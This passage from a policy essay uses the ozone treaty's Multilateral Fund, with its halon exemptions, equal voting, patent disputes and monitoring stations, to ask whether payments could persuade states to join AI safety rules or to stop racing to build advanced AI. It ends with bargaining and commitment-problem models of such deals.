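The ozone treaty's penalties are weak and its inspectors have missed a large breach, yet most governments have kept to it. One common explanation is that the treaty never affected anything states regard as vital. On this view, governments could give up CFCs for money because refrigeration doesn't decide wars, but they would never accept money to give up a weapon or control over their own affairs.

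The ozone case did involve security and sovereignty. Halons protected tank crews and warships, and American military rules required manufacturers to clean electronics with a CFC. Developing countries cared a great deal about who would control the Fund, and some of them still complain about foreign patents. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on how to run new stations that would measure the chemicals in the air, partly because potential host countries worried about their data.

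### Halons in tanks, ships and aircraft

A shell that pierces an armored vehicle can turn fuel or hydraulic fluid into a burning mist. Many tanks had systems that detected the flash and flooded the crew compartment with halon 1301 within about a quarter of a second. The gas interrupts the chemical reactions that keep a flame going, and people can safely breathe it for a few minutes at the concentration needed to put out the fire. Carbon dioxide would put out the fire too, but it would suffocate the crew. Navies used halon 1301 in ship and submarine engine rooms for the same reason, and air forces used it to protect engines and fuel tanks.

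The treaty allowed these uses because it limits consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Under this definition, a navy that refills its extinguishers from its own stock consumes nothing. When developed countries stopped producing halons at the end of 1993, their armed forces could keep using their stocks and could buy recycled halon from owners who no longer needed it. The United States built a military reserve of halons and CFCs in Richmond, Virginia.

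A country that ran short could ask the other parties for an essential-use exemption to allow new production. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, that no feasible alternative existed, and that existing stocks could not meet the need. The parties granted Russia this exemption in the late 1990s for halon 2402, which Soviet designers had used widely in military equipment.

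US and EU laws made similar allowances. The US Clean Air Act lets the president authorize the production and use of halons and one CFC for national security if there is no adequate substitute, but only as far as the Montreal Protocol permits. In 2010 the European Union listed the crew compartments of armored vehicles and the engine rooms of warships among its "critical uses" of halon, with deadlines for ending them as late as 2040.

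Armed forces found substitutes to use in much of their new equipment. For example, the US Navy chose an HFC for the engine bays of its F/A-18E/F fighter. The parties have since restricted HFCs too, so armed forces may have to replace some of these substitutes.

These arrangements meant that no government had to choose between the treaty and the safety of its soldiers. The ozone case therefore provides little evidence about whether money can buy a security concession. The armed forces with the most halon-dependent equipment belonged largely to the United States, its allies and the Soviet Union, none of which received money from the Fund. These states gave up new halon production without payment and kept their stocks.

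### How the US military stopped requiring a CFC

Electronics manufacturers used the solvent CFC-113 to wash flux off circuit boards after soldering. Flux helps solder stick but can leave a corrosive residue. The US military wanted very clean boards because a missile may sit in storage for years before use, and military specifications in effect required CFC-113. Many companies followed the same specifications for civilian products to avoid running two production lines, which slowed the switch to substitutes in a large part of the electronics industry.

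In the late 1980s the Defense Department, the EPA and the electronics industry set up a joint testing program. They measured how clean a standard circuit board was after washing with a CFC-113 solvent, then made that result the benchmark. A manufacturer could use any alternative that did at least as well. Water-based cleaners and solvents made from citrus or pine oils passed. Other companies adopted fluxes that left so little residue that the boards needed no washing.

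In 1992 Congress went further and barred new defense contracts from requiring the most damaging ozone-depleting chemicals. A new contract could keep an old specification that called for them only if a senior official found that there was no suitable substitute.

The military needed clean circuit boards, but its specification required one particular way of cleaning them. Once engineers separated the need for cleanliness from the method, the security objection to phasing out CFC-113 mostly disappeared. Halons were harder to replace because it was difficult to find another fire suppressant that was as fast, light and breathable.

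### The halon that aircraft still need

Civil aircraft are the clearest remaining example. TEAP's fire experts told the parties in July 2026 that engines and cargo compartments still rely on halon 1301, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). They expect aircraft designs now in production to need it for at least another 50 years, but they project the supply will run out around 2035, give or take four years.

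That leaves a gap of roughly four decades. The experts know of no new fire suppressant under active development. The European Union and the United States have approved a chemical called 2-BTP for some uses, such as handheld extinguishers, but it may fall under new restrictions on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. The aviation industry will not commit to 2-BTP unless it is confident that the chemical will remain usable for the next 12 to 25 years.

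Governments are already trying to make the halon supply last. Australia wants owners to avoid destroying halon that could be reclaimed, and the United States is concerned that some owners destroy it for short-term financial gain. Fixing leaks would also help. If these measures aren't enough, the parties may have to approve new production under the essential-use process, which India wants to simplify so that it works better for developing countries.

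A halon shortage would be a serious problem for airlines, and probably for air forces that fly military versions of civilian aircraft. But it would affect rivals in much the same way, and the parties have had a procedure for dealing with it since 1992. Companies still make halon 1301 as a raw material for a pesticide, so the capacity to produce it still exists.

### Control of the money

Developing countries had a more direct concern about sovereignty in 1990. If the World Bank controlled the Fund, as the United States proposed, donors would have most of the influence. Votes at the bank depend mainly on how much capital each member has subscribed, and a few rich countries together held close to a majority. Many developing countries had also borrowed from the bank in the 1980s on condition that they cut subsidies, open their markets or sell state companies. They had reason to fear that money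 for refrigerator factories would come with similar demands.

The Executive Committee gave developing countries an equal share of control over the Fund. Seven of its members come from donor countries and seven from developing countries, and each group elects its own. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each have two of the developing countries' seats for 2027. The seventh rotates among the regions and goes to Africa that year. The chair alternates every year between donors and recipients. In 2026 the chair came from Lesotho and the vice-chair from Australia.

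The Committee tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the donors and a majority of the recipients. Each member has one vote, however much it pays. With all 14 members voting, the rule works like this:

| Donors in favor | Recipients in favor | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because most recipients oppose it |
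| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails, because most donors oppose it |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, because it is short of two-thirds |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |

Four members of either group can therefore block any decision. Without the second requirement, the seven donors would have needed to win over only three recipients, which might not have been hard for countries with large aid budgets.

*The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999) calls this equality of votes "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". Other environmental funds copied it only in part. In 1994 the Global Environment Facility, which pays for climate and biodiversity projects, adopted a rule that a vote passes only with the support of 60 percent of its member countries and of countries that provide 60 percent of contributions. Its largest donors therefore have more weight than in the Multilateral Fund.

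Equal voting gave recipients a veto over new conditions, but they still accepted import licenses, quotas and inspections, all of which reach into domestic administration. However, their own representatives had agreed to these terms, which concerned the controlled chemicals rather than a country's whole economic policy.

Donors also kept some control. According to the Multilateral Fund, a donor can spend up to 20 percent of its contribution on eligible projects it selects in developing countries. More importantly, recipients cannot outvote donors on the size of each replenishment, because the parties set it under the same double-majority rule, which requires most donors to agree.

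The parties have mostly made decisions without invoking the voting rules. In July 2026, a dispute over seats on the committee that reviews compliance seemed likely to force a vote, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported would have been the first under the Protocol. The parties settled it by acclamation instead. The veto can still matter a lot when nobody uses it, because everyone drafting a proposal knows that both groups must accept it.

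### Patents and foreign suppliers

The Fund did less to protect developing countries from the companies that owned the new technology. The London amendment required every party to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes and related technology to developing countries under "fair and most favourable conditions". But private companies held most of the patents and were not parties to the treaty, and nothing in the text obliged DuPont or Imperial Chemical Industries to sell a license.

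The best-known complaint came from India. In the 1990s Indian chemical makers wanted to produce HFC-134a, the main replacement for the CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Jayashree Watal, an Indian specialist in intellectual property, later described the terms one foreign company offered. It asked for $25 million for the technology, which the Indian side valued at $2 million to $8 million. It would instead accept majority ownership of a joint venture, or limits on exports from the Indian plant. The Indian firms rejected all of these terms.

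For the foreign company, a low price would have created a competitor with cheaper labor. The terms left the Indian firms to either lose control of the business or stay out of world markets. The dispute was about industrial independence as well as money, and Indian officials understandably brought it up for years afterward.

The Fund responded by covering license fees in its grants. This worked when the technology's owner would sell at a price the Committee considered reasonable, but it could not help a firm whose supplier refused to sell or wanted a share of the company. The Fund also paid India to end CFC production, but the payment did not include the right to make the replacement.

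Alternatives that nobody could monopolize did more to limit the problem. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and a company in eastern Germany developed a refrigerator that used ordinary hydrocarbons such as isobutane, and Greenpeace encouraged other manufacturers to copy it. Chinese companies and Godrej in India adopted the technology. Hydrocarbons can burn, so factories needed new safety equipment, which the Fund could pay for. Refrigerator makers that disliked the price of HFC-134a could now use hydrocarbons instead.

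Firms could also develop their own processes, as the Indian chemical company SRF did for HFC-134a, which it was producing by the late 2000s. China went from buying the technology to being the world's largest producer of HFCs. Many firms did depend on foreign suppliers, but for China and India, the two countries whose participation mattered most, this dependence was partly temporary.

The complaints have returned with each new generation of chemicals. At the July 2026 meeting, India said that intellectual property was a barrier to using climate-friendly propellants in asthma inhalers, which Indian companies manufacture. TEAP's experts had identified two such propellants. Companies have launched inhalers in Britain that use one of them, and have won approval in several other rich markets. The experts warned that even small price increases can hurt patients and smaller manufacturers in developing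 countries.

Foam makers have a similar problem. Many in developing countries still use an HFC because the newer chemicals cost more, and Argentina complained that Latin America has only one supplier of foam-blowing agents. A single supplier can raise its price or fail to deliver. This is a serious commercial risk for a foam maker, but it gives the supplier's government very little power over Argentina.

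### Who may measure the air?

Recipients have guarded information most closely in the dispute over monitoring stations. The parties want more stations because large gaps in the existing network left scientists unable to locate all the illegal CFC-11 or explain the excess HFC-23. In a 2024 decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed to evaluate possible sites and described regional monitoring as "the first stage" in a more comprehensive approach to finding where emissions come from.

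The plan is to start each station cheaply, with staff filling flasks with air twice a week for about six months. If the site proves suitable, they collect samples more often and may later install instruments that measure the air almost continuously.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) maps the areas that ten proposed stations could cover. Circles of 500 and 1,000 kilometers around each station show roughly how far away it could detect emissions, and many cross national borders. Scientists advising the parties held informal talks with a possible host in each of five priority regions. By July 2026, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had told the Secretariat they were interested, but India and Saudi Arabia had not.

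Both countries stressed at the July meeting that hosting a station was voluntary and that the network would not be a policing mechanism. Iran asked whether neighbors within range of a station would also have to agree to it. If their consent were required, any country could stop a neighbor from measuring air that had blown across the border.

Money was not the main obstacle. In June the Fund's Executive Committee had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot stations and another $1.8 million to keep three others running. The European Union was also trying to raise €4.5 million for at least three stations.

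The Fund's offer came with strict terms, though. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) reproduces a model agreement for host countries. The government must promise in advance to make the station's data openly available. It gets the money in instalments, and before each one it must show that the data were available in every relevant year. It must return all the equipment the Fund bought if the station stops operating or sharing data, or whenever the Committee asks.

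These terms are sensible for a donor that wants reliable information. A government might find them less acceptable, because it would help pay for a station whose results could embarrass it, and it could not withhold those results while its own officials checked them.

The parties took up the question in Kigali in November. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they discussed who would govern and pay for the stations, how to share the data and who would be liable, but could not agree on the operating arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) says that possible hosts were still worried about legal liability and protecting "sovereign data". A host might worry, for example, about who would be responsible if a local factory or a neighboring country were wrongly blamed because of a station's measurement.

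The failure delays the network but does not give every government a veto over it. The Committee had already approved the money for the pilot stations, and three countries wanted to pursue the idea. A suspect country's neighbors can also take the measurements, as South Korea and Japan did when their stations traced CFC-11 to eastern China. Bangladesh has a monitoring site on Bhola Island, within range of parts of India. China is building a large station and a calibration facility.

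Governments have also resisted milder kinds of exposure. In July, Canada, the European Union and three other countries proposed that the Secretariat tell all parties which of them had missed the annual deadline for reporting data. India objected that publishing names could seem punitive, and many developing countries wanted any new reporting measures to remain voluntary. The parties put off a decision on the wider package until 2027.

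These measurements would reveal little. An air sample can show that a region emits more HFC-23 than its government reports, but it cannot expose a company's manufacturing process or anything about a country's defenses. Even this limited information has caused a dispute almost four decades into a successful treaty, which suggests that paying for a monitoring system is easier than getting governments to accept it.

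### What a country could lose by joining

None of these disputes gave one country much power over another. If a government had given up CFCs while a rival secretly kept them, the rival would have had slightly cheaper refrigerators and foam. It could not have used that advantage to defeat the other country's army, shut down its economy or dictate its policies. The few uses that mattered to armed forces were small enough to exempt or to supply from stockpiles.

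A country could also reverse its decision. The Protocol allows a party to withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound by the controls for four years. CFCs are old chemicals with well-known recipes, and the illegal producers in China showed that small plants can make them. A government that withdrew would have faced trade bans and the cost of rebuilding its factories, but it could have regained the production capacity it gave up.

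The other stakes were real but negotiable. Recipients feared that donors would use the money to control them, and having votes on the Executive Committee eased most of that fear. Licenses and the spread of unpatented alternatives dealt with much of the dependence on foreign technology, though some Indian firms found the price unfair. The argument over monitoring remains unsettled, but a country that hosts monitoring risks embarrassment or pressure to enforce its own rules, not the loss of its independence. Giving up CFCs did not leave any country at another's mercy, which is what a state might fear if it stopped racing for advanced AI.

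## Who would be paid in an AI race, and with what?

Very few states could win a race to build advanced AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, January 2025) named the United States and China as the main contenders, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. Nearly every other government is outside the race, though its cooperation may still matter.

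Compensation could therefore go to two kinds of state. A country outside the race might receive it for adopting common safety rules and refusing to host developers who want to avoid them. It might also go to a rival that could plausibly win, in return for stopping or accepting second place.

The Multilateral Fund looks much more like a payment to countries outside the race than a payment to a rival. Its donors worried mainly about future growth in CFC use and about factories moving to places without limits. A country with no AI industry raises similar worries because it could rent land and electricity to a company that finds the rules at home too strict, or resell chips that other governments have restricted. It could also follow safety rules and still use AI in its hospitals and banks, much as countries that gave up CFCs kept their refrigerators, whereas a rival that stopped would give up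 the chance to win.

China was one of the Fund's most important recipients, but in AI it is the main rival of the United States and itself offers help to developing countries. What it accepted for closing CFC plants is therefore a poor guide to what it would accept for giving up advanced AI.

### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or social benefits. They group the options by what the recipient gets.

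| What the recipient gets | Examples | Nearest equivalent in the ozone case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, data, training methods, engineers | Patents and new factory equipment | May create new competitors |
| Access to AI systems | Subsidized services, freely downloadable models | Substitute chemicals from a foreign supplier | The provider may be able to cut off access |
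| Financial proceeds | Cash, company shares, a global fund | The Fund's grants | Companies and taxpayers must agree to pay |

Money is the most flexible of these, since a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. Resources are the least flexible. Chips are of little use to a country without engineers or reliable electricity, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow, low-risk applications in areas such as health and farming.

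They also set out five objections to benefit sharing. One is that it may be redundant, because AI spreads through markets anyway. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and prices were falling fast. A donor can't win much cooperation by offering something the recipient would soon have had for nothing. But cost was still a barrier for heavier users. At early 2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia.

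Benefit sharing may also be intractable, since companies and governments would have to give up money. Only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Sharing AI may increase risks by giving more actors access to dangerous systems or by adding competitors who cut corners on safety. Geopolitics may also prevent sharing, because governments will be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their power. Finally, a provider could coerce recipients, for example by threatening to cut off a country whose public services depend on its models.

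The objections about risk and coercion apply mainly to sharing resources and access. A grant to train inspectors gives nobody a dangerous model, and nobody can cut off money that a country has already spent. This is a reason for an AI fund to pay for specific, approved costs, as the Multilateral Fund does. The coercion objection would still apply to later instalments, which is why equal voting was so important to the Fund's recipients.

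The best-known plan for sharing proceeds is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that were extraordinarily large relative to world economic output. The promise would be cheap to make early on, when no company could be confident of earning that much.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year. A company must give away 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of any profits above that. A company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing. One with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $11 billion on the lower band and $240 billion on the profits above it.

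OpenAI came closest to this idea. It originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to the nonprofit. A company has more reason to resist such a promise once it expects to earn a fortune, so the best time to get one may already have passed.

The windfall clause was also not meant to pay governments for restraint. Recipients would get the money whether or not their governments followed any rules on AI, so it would work as a side payment only if someone added conditions.

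### Benefits for members and trade limits for everyone else

Some proposals do add conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans for AI treaties and finds that several use benefits to attract states that are not at the forefront of development. It also describes a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues that relies on trade. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose governments enforce its safety standards. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

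Benefits and trade limits would work together much as they did in the Montreal Protocol, with the trade limits reducing the payment needed to persuade a country.

Trager and colleagues propose two kinds of trade limit. Certified countries would stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to uncertified ones, much as the Protocol bans exporting CFCs to non-members. They would also refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them. The parties to the ozone treaty dropped a similar ban as unworkable, and customs officers would have at least as much trouble telling whether a company had used AI to design a shoe. A ban on all goods from an uncertified country would be easier to enforce, but it would also hurt importers and be harder to justify.

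Political leaders have begun to make similar arguments. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a summit in Barbados that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### Who cites the ozone treaty as a model?

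Writers on AI cite the Montreal Protocol for different reasons, and only some cite it for its payments. Grey and Segerie (2025) come closest to using the Fund as a model in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where they argue that the Protocol's financial assistance and technology transfer made cooperation attractive to developing countries. The evidence on China and India supports this, although trade bans also encouraged cooperation.

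*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international body do all the most advanced AI research while other developers stay below a limit. It cites the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as evidence that countries can restrict a dangerous technology together. Its precedent for sharing benefits is a trade agreement that lets developing countries make patented medicines. The ozone comparison is weak because a country that joined the scheme would get no substitute to make for itself and would have to leave the most advanced AI to that body.

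Proposals for an AI fund often borrow from global health rather than from the Multilateral Fund. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to give underserved societies access to the technology, and compared it to the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Dennis and colleagues mention the same two bodies. The Multilateral Fund is a better precedent for a donor that wants something in return, because it pays countries to obey limits, while health funds pay for something the recipient wants anyway.

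### What the UN, China and the United States have offered

The UN's plan for an AI fund is closer to the health model. In September 2024 its High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, for financing options. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, submitted in July 2025, sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and few experts to those that build leading models. The poorest would start with a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services and paid for from their own revenue, philanthropy or aid. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

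At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund, according to eTrade for all's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for it, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports. The fund was still a proposal when he spoke in Barbados on November 23, and he leaves office at the end of December.

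Even if governments agree to it, the UN's fund would differ from the Multilateral Fund in two ways. First, donors to the Multilateral Fund divide the bill by a fixed scale, but the UN is considering voluntary contributions. Lawfare warns that voluntary contributions make up more than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's budget, so donors can withdraw them at any time and have a lot of influence over what the organization does. Second, the Multilateral Fund pays for specific duties under a treaty. No AI treaty sets comparable limits, so the UN's money would mostly build skills and infrastructure. The advisory body hoped that the fund would also encourage "habits of cooperation", a much vaguer goal than giving up CFCs by a deadline.

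A levy on the industry could provide steadier money. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes requiring developers to hold permits for the computing power they use. Governments could auction the permits and spend some of the revenue on AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies.

China has made its own offer to developing countries. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made shared benefits one of its principles and promised help with infrastructure and access to AI products. Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026) reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a working group with Chinese and foreign experts,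 also proposes AI development funds, with the Global Environment Facility rather than the Multilateral Fund as the precedent.

The American offers have been small or commercial. In 2024 the Biden administration announced a $100 million partnership to provide training and access to AI in developing countries. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorized less than $8 million for AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. These exports may spread AI widely, but the countries receiving them would be paying for them.

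The White House has also resisted the kind of institution that could run a common fund. On September 23, 2026, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Competition between the United States and China could make it harder to attach conditions to this help. The ozone donors contributed to one fund, so a government that disliked its terms had no equally large alternative. A government that finds one country's safety conditions too strict may be able to get chips or models from the other. Unless the two countries agree on minimum conditions, each will be tempted to relax its own to win customers and allies.

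### Offers to a rival

Two widely read essays from 2024 describe a bargain with the rival itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should build a clear lead and then, once it was obvious that it would win, offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of the most powerful AI, and in return the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He thought they would agree because they would know they could not win, and he thought the offer would make a desperate attack or sabotage less likely.

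Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, limit its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Its strongest opponents would become isolated and eventually find it better to stop competing and take the same deal. Both writers drew on the history of nuclear bargains.

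In Amodei's version, the coalition first offers benefits to countries outside the race, and their support helps to put pressure on the rival. Growing membership of the Montreal Protocol put pressure on the countries that stayed out in roughly the same way. But those countries faced losing trade in a few products, while Amodei's coalition would confront its opponents with superior military force. The opponents would receive the benefits as part of the terms for giving in.

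Dennis and colleagues treat paying a rival as a special case. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect such a program to face greater political and security obstacles than help for poorer countries.

Diplomacy since then has been far more modest. The Center on International Cooperation describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" in 2026. Such a deal may help the two governments manage an emergency, but it doesn't require either to accept second place.

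### What would the incremental cost be?

The Fund's idea of incremental cost applies fairly well to a country outside the race. Suppose a country would have spent $40 million a year on AI services from uncertified suppliers, and comparable certified services cost $46 million. It must also set up a testing office for $5 million and run it for $3 million a year. Over two years, the extra cost is $12 million for services and $11 million for the office. If the safer systems prevent $2 million in losses from security failures over that period, the country's incremental cost is $21 million.

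The calculation would go out of date faster than it did for refrigerators, because AI prices and products change within months. The Fund could also compare projects by the kilogram, but the nearest unit for AI is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, and experts disagree about how many are dangerous. Proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would begin regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better methods also let developers do more with the same number of calculations, so a fixed price for each one would soon stop reflecting what it can achieve.

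For a rival, the cost of not racing includes the chance of winning. Say that winning is worth *G* more to it than losing, that its chance of winning is *p*, and that it would save *K* by not racing. If it cares only about the average outcome, the smallest payment it will accept is

*pG* − *K*

Suppose *G* is $10 trillion and *K* is $500 billion. A rival that gives itself a 20 percent chance of winning will want at least $1.5 trillion to stop. At 5 percent, it would be willing to stop without payment. This is why Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly ahead. But governments disagree about who is winning, and each keeps secrets from the other. If the leader thinks the rival's chance is 5 percent and the rival thinks it is 20 percent, the leader will see no reason to pay anything near the rival's price.

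The form of payment can also change the price. Dennis and colleagues cite Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), whose models suggest that sharing AI technology can draw a lagging state into a race by narrowing the gap. In the example, if shared chips or training methods raised the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent, the smallest payment it would accept would triple, from $500 billion to $1.5 trillion. Cash carries some of the same risk, because the rival could spend it on chips unless someone could check how it was used.

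A rival that feared an AI disaster would accept a smaller payment to stop racing. If it believed that stopping would remove a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $20 trillion, it would accept $1 trillion less. However, it would get that benefit only if the leader became more careful once it faced less competition. A state that stops racing may still be exposed to whatever the winner builds, whereas a country that gave up CFCs reduced the damage to its own people regardless of what others did.

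### How large the sums might be

The AI industry already handles far more money than the Fund ever has. The Fund approved about $4.5 billion in 35 years. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI alone took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $4.5 billion every six weeks.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| UN target for a global AI fund | 3 |
| Multilateral Fund approvals, 1991 to June 2026 | 4.5 |
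| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 10 |
| Some proposals for an international AI organization, according to Lawfare | More than 100 |
| Payment to the rival in the example above | 1,500 |

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so its revenue was not spare cash, and it would have owed nothing under a windfall clause. Still, the comparison suggests that a fund for countries outside the race is affordable. A 2 percent levy on OpenAI's revenue at that rate would raise $800 million a year, more than the Multilateral Fund's entire budget for 2027 to 2029.

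The hypothetical payment to a rival is more than 300 times what the Multilateral Fund has approved since 1991. Few governments could raise that much in advance, so most of it would probably have to come from the winner's profits on the AI that the rival had agreed not to build. The rival would therefore have to stop development before receiving most of the money and trust the winner to pay.

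## Why might payment fail to satisfy a state that expects to lose?

A state that stops racing to build advanced AI gives up bargaining power at once. By the time most of the payment it was promised is due, the winner may be strong enough to keep the money and ignore any complaint. A state that expects this will keep racing, even if both sides would be better off with a deal.

A state that expects to lose may not trust the winner to keep paying, which political scientists call a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) uses this problem to help explain why governments fight. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still miss it because each side bluffs about its strength, or because one cannot trust the other to keep its word. A powerful state's promise is harder to rely on than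 a company's contract because no court can make the state pay.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

### When a concession changes who is stronger

Some bargains concern sources of power. The Golan Heights overlook northern Israel, for example, and whichever army holds them is better placed to fight the next war. A government might be willing to give up such a place once, but only if the other side will not use its new strength to demand more.

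Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large, rapid shift in power causes both this case and several others that Fearon had described. Suppose one state is strong now but expects to become weak. Its rival can offer to compensate it for not attacking. But if the compensation is large, some of it has to come later, when the rival is stronger and has little reason to pay. The first state can foresee this, so it attacks while it is still strong.

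A state that could still win an AI race is in the strong state's position. It can compete today but may be unable to once it has closed its laboratories and its rival has moved ahead, so it has a reason to race while it still can.

In a simplified form that ignores the delay between payments, Powell's condition for a bargain to fail is

*A*₁ − *A*₀ > *V* − (*A*₀ + *B*₀)

*V* is everything the two sides could share if they cooperated. *A*₀ and *B*₀ are what the future winner and the future loser could each secure by competing now, and *A*₁ is what the winner could secure after the loser has stopped. The left-hand side is the winner's gain in power, and the right-hand side is what the two sides together save by avoiding the contest.

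Powell's examples are about war. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, patient governments will fail to agree once one side expects its chance of victory to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

### A race for a prize of 100

Imagine that two states are competing to build an AI worth 100 to whichever succeeds. Each has an even chance of winning and spends 10 on the race. Because they are in a hurry, there is a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for either. To each state, racing is worth

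0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 30

Now one state offers a payment of 40 if the other stops racing. Without a competitor, the paying state can work slowly enough to avoid the catastrophe. For simplicity, assume that it also saves the cost of racing.

| Outcome | State that stops | State that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30 | 30 |
| One stops and the winner keeps its promise | 40 | 60 |
| One stops and the winner pays only what the loser can enforce | 5 | 95 |

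Both states prefer the promised deal to the race. But the winner would pay only after winning, when it could gain another 35 by breaking its promise. If the loser expects to receive only the 5 it could enforce, it will race, and the two states will share 60 instead of 100. In Powell's terms, the winner's power would grow by 65, from 30 to 95, while avoiding the race saves only 40.

The loser does not have to be certain of the winner's honesty. If it thinks the winner will pay in full with probability *q* and otherwise pay 5, it will stop when

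40*q* + 5(1 − *q*) > 30

This requires *q* to be above about 71 percent. That is a lot of trust to place in a rival, especially since different people may be running its government when the payment is due.

A state with a poor chance of winning needs less trust. If its chance is 20 percent, racing is worth only 6, so the 5 it can enforce is nearly enough. The commitment problem is therefore worst in a close race. But a state with little hope of winning might still attack or sabotage the leader. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals could be tempted into a preventive war if they believed American AI was about to threaten their survival.

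This makes it harder to decide when to offer a deal. Waiting until the United States is clearly ahead, as Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed, reduces what it has to offer but also leaves the loser less able to enforce the winner's promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for agreeing early. Before anyone knows who will win, a state should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has a reason to share. Terms are easier to agree on early, but something still has to bind the winner later.

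### Why the ozone payments did not have this problem

After India agreed to close its CFC plants, it could still refuse the next round of cuts, and the donors still needed it to accept them. Paying India therefore did little to change either side's power, so it gave neither side much opportunity to exploit the other.

In another of Fearon's papers, *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, states first bargain over the terms of a deal and then enter a repeated game in which each can respond to the other's cheating. The Multilateral Fund's instalments and three-yearly replenishments fit that description well. An AI race might have no second phase, because the winner might not need anything the loser could withhold.

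Small steps could still help if power changed gradually. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. In the model, if a small loss of territory causes only a small loss of strength, the state losing territory never fights, even though each concession leads to another. The other state keeps each demand just small enough that conceding is no worse than going to war.

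In the simplest version, one state makes all the demands, and a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The slice it loses in each round is

*c*(1 − *δ*)²

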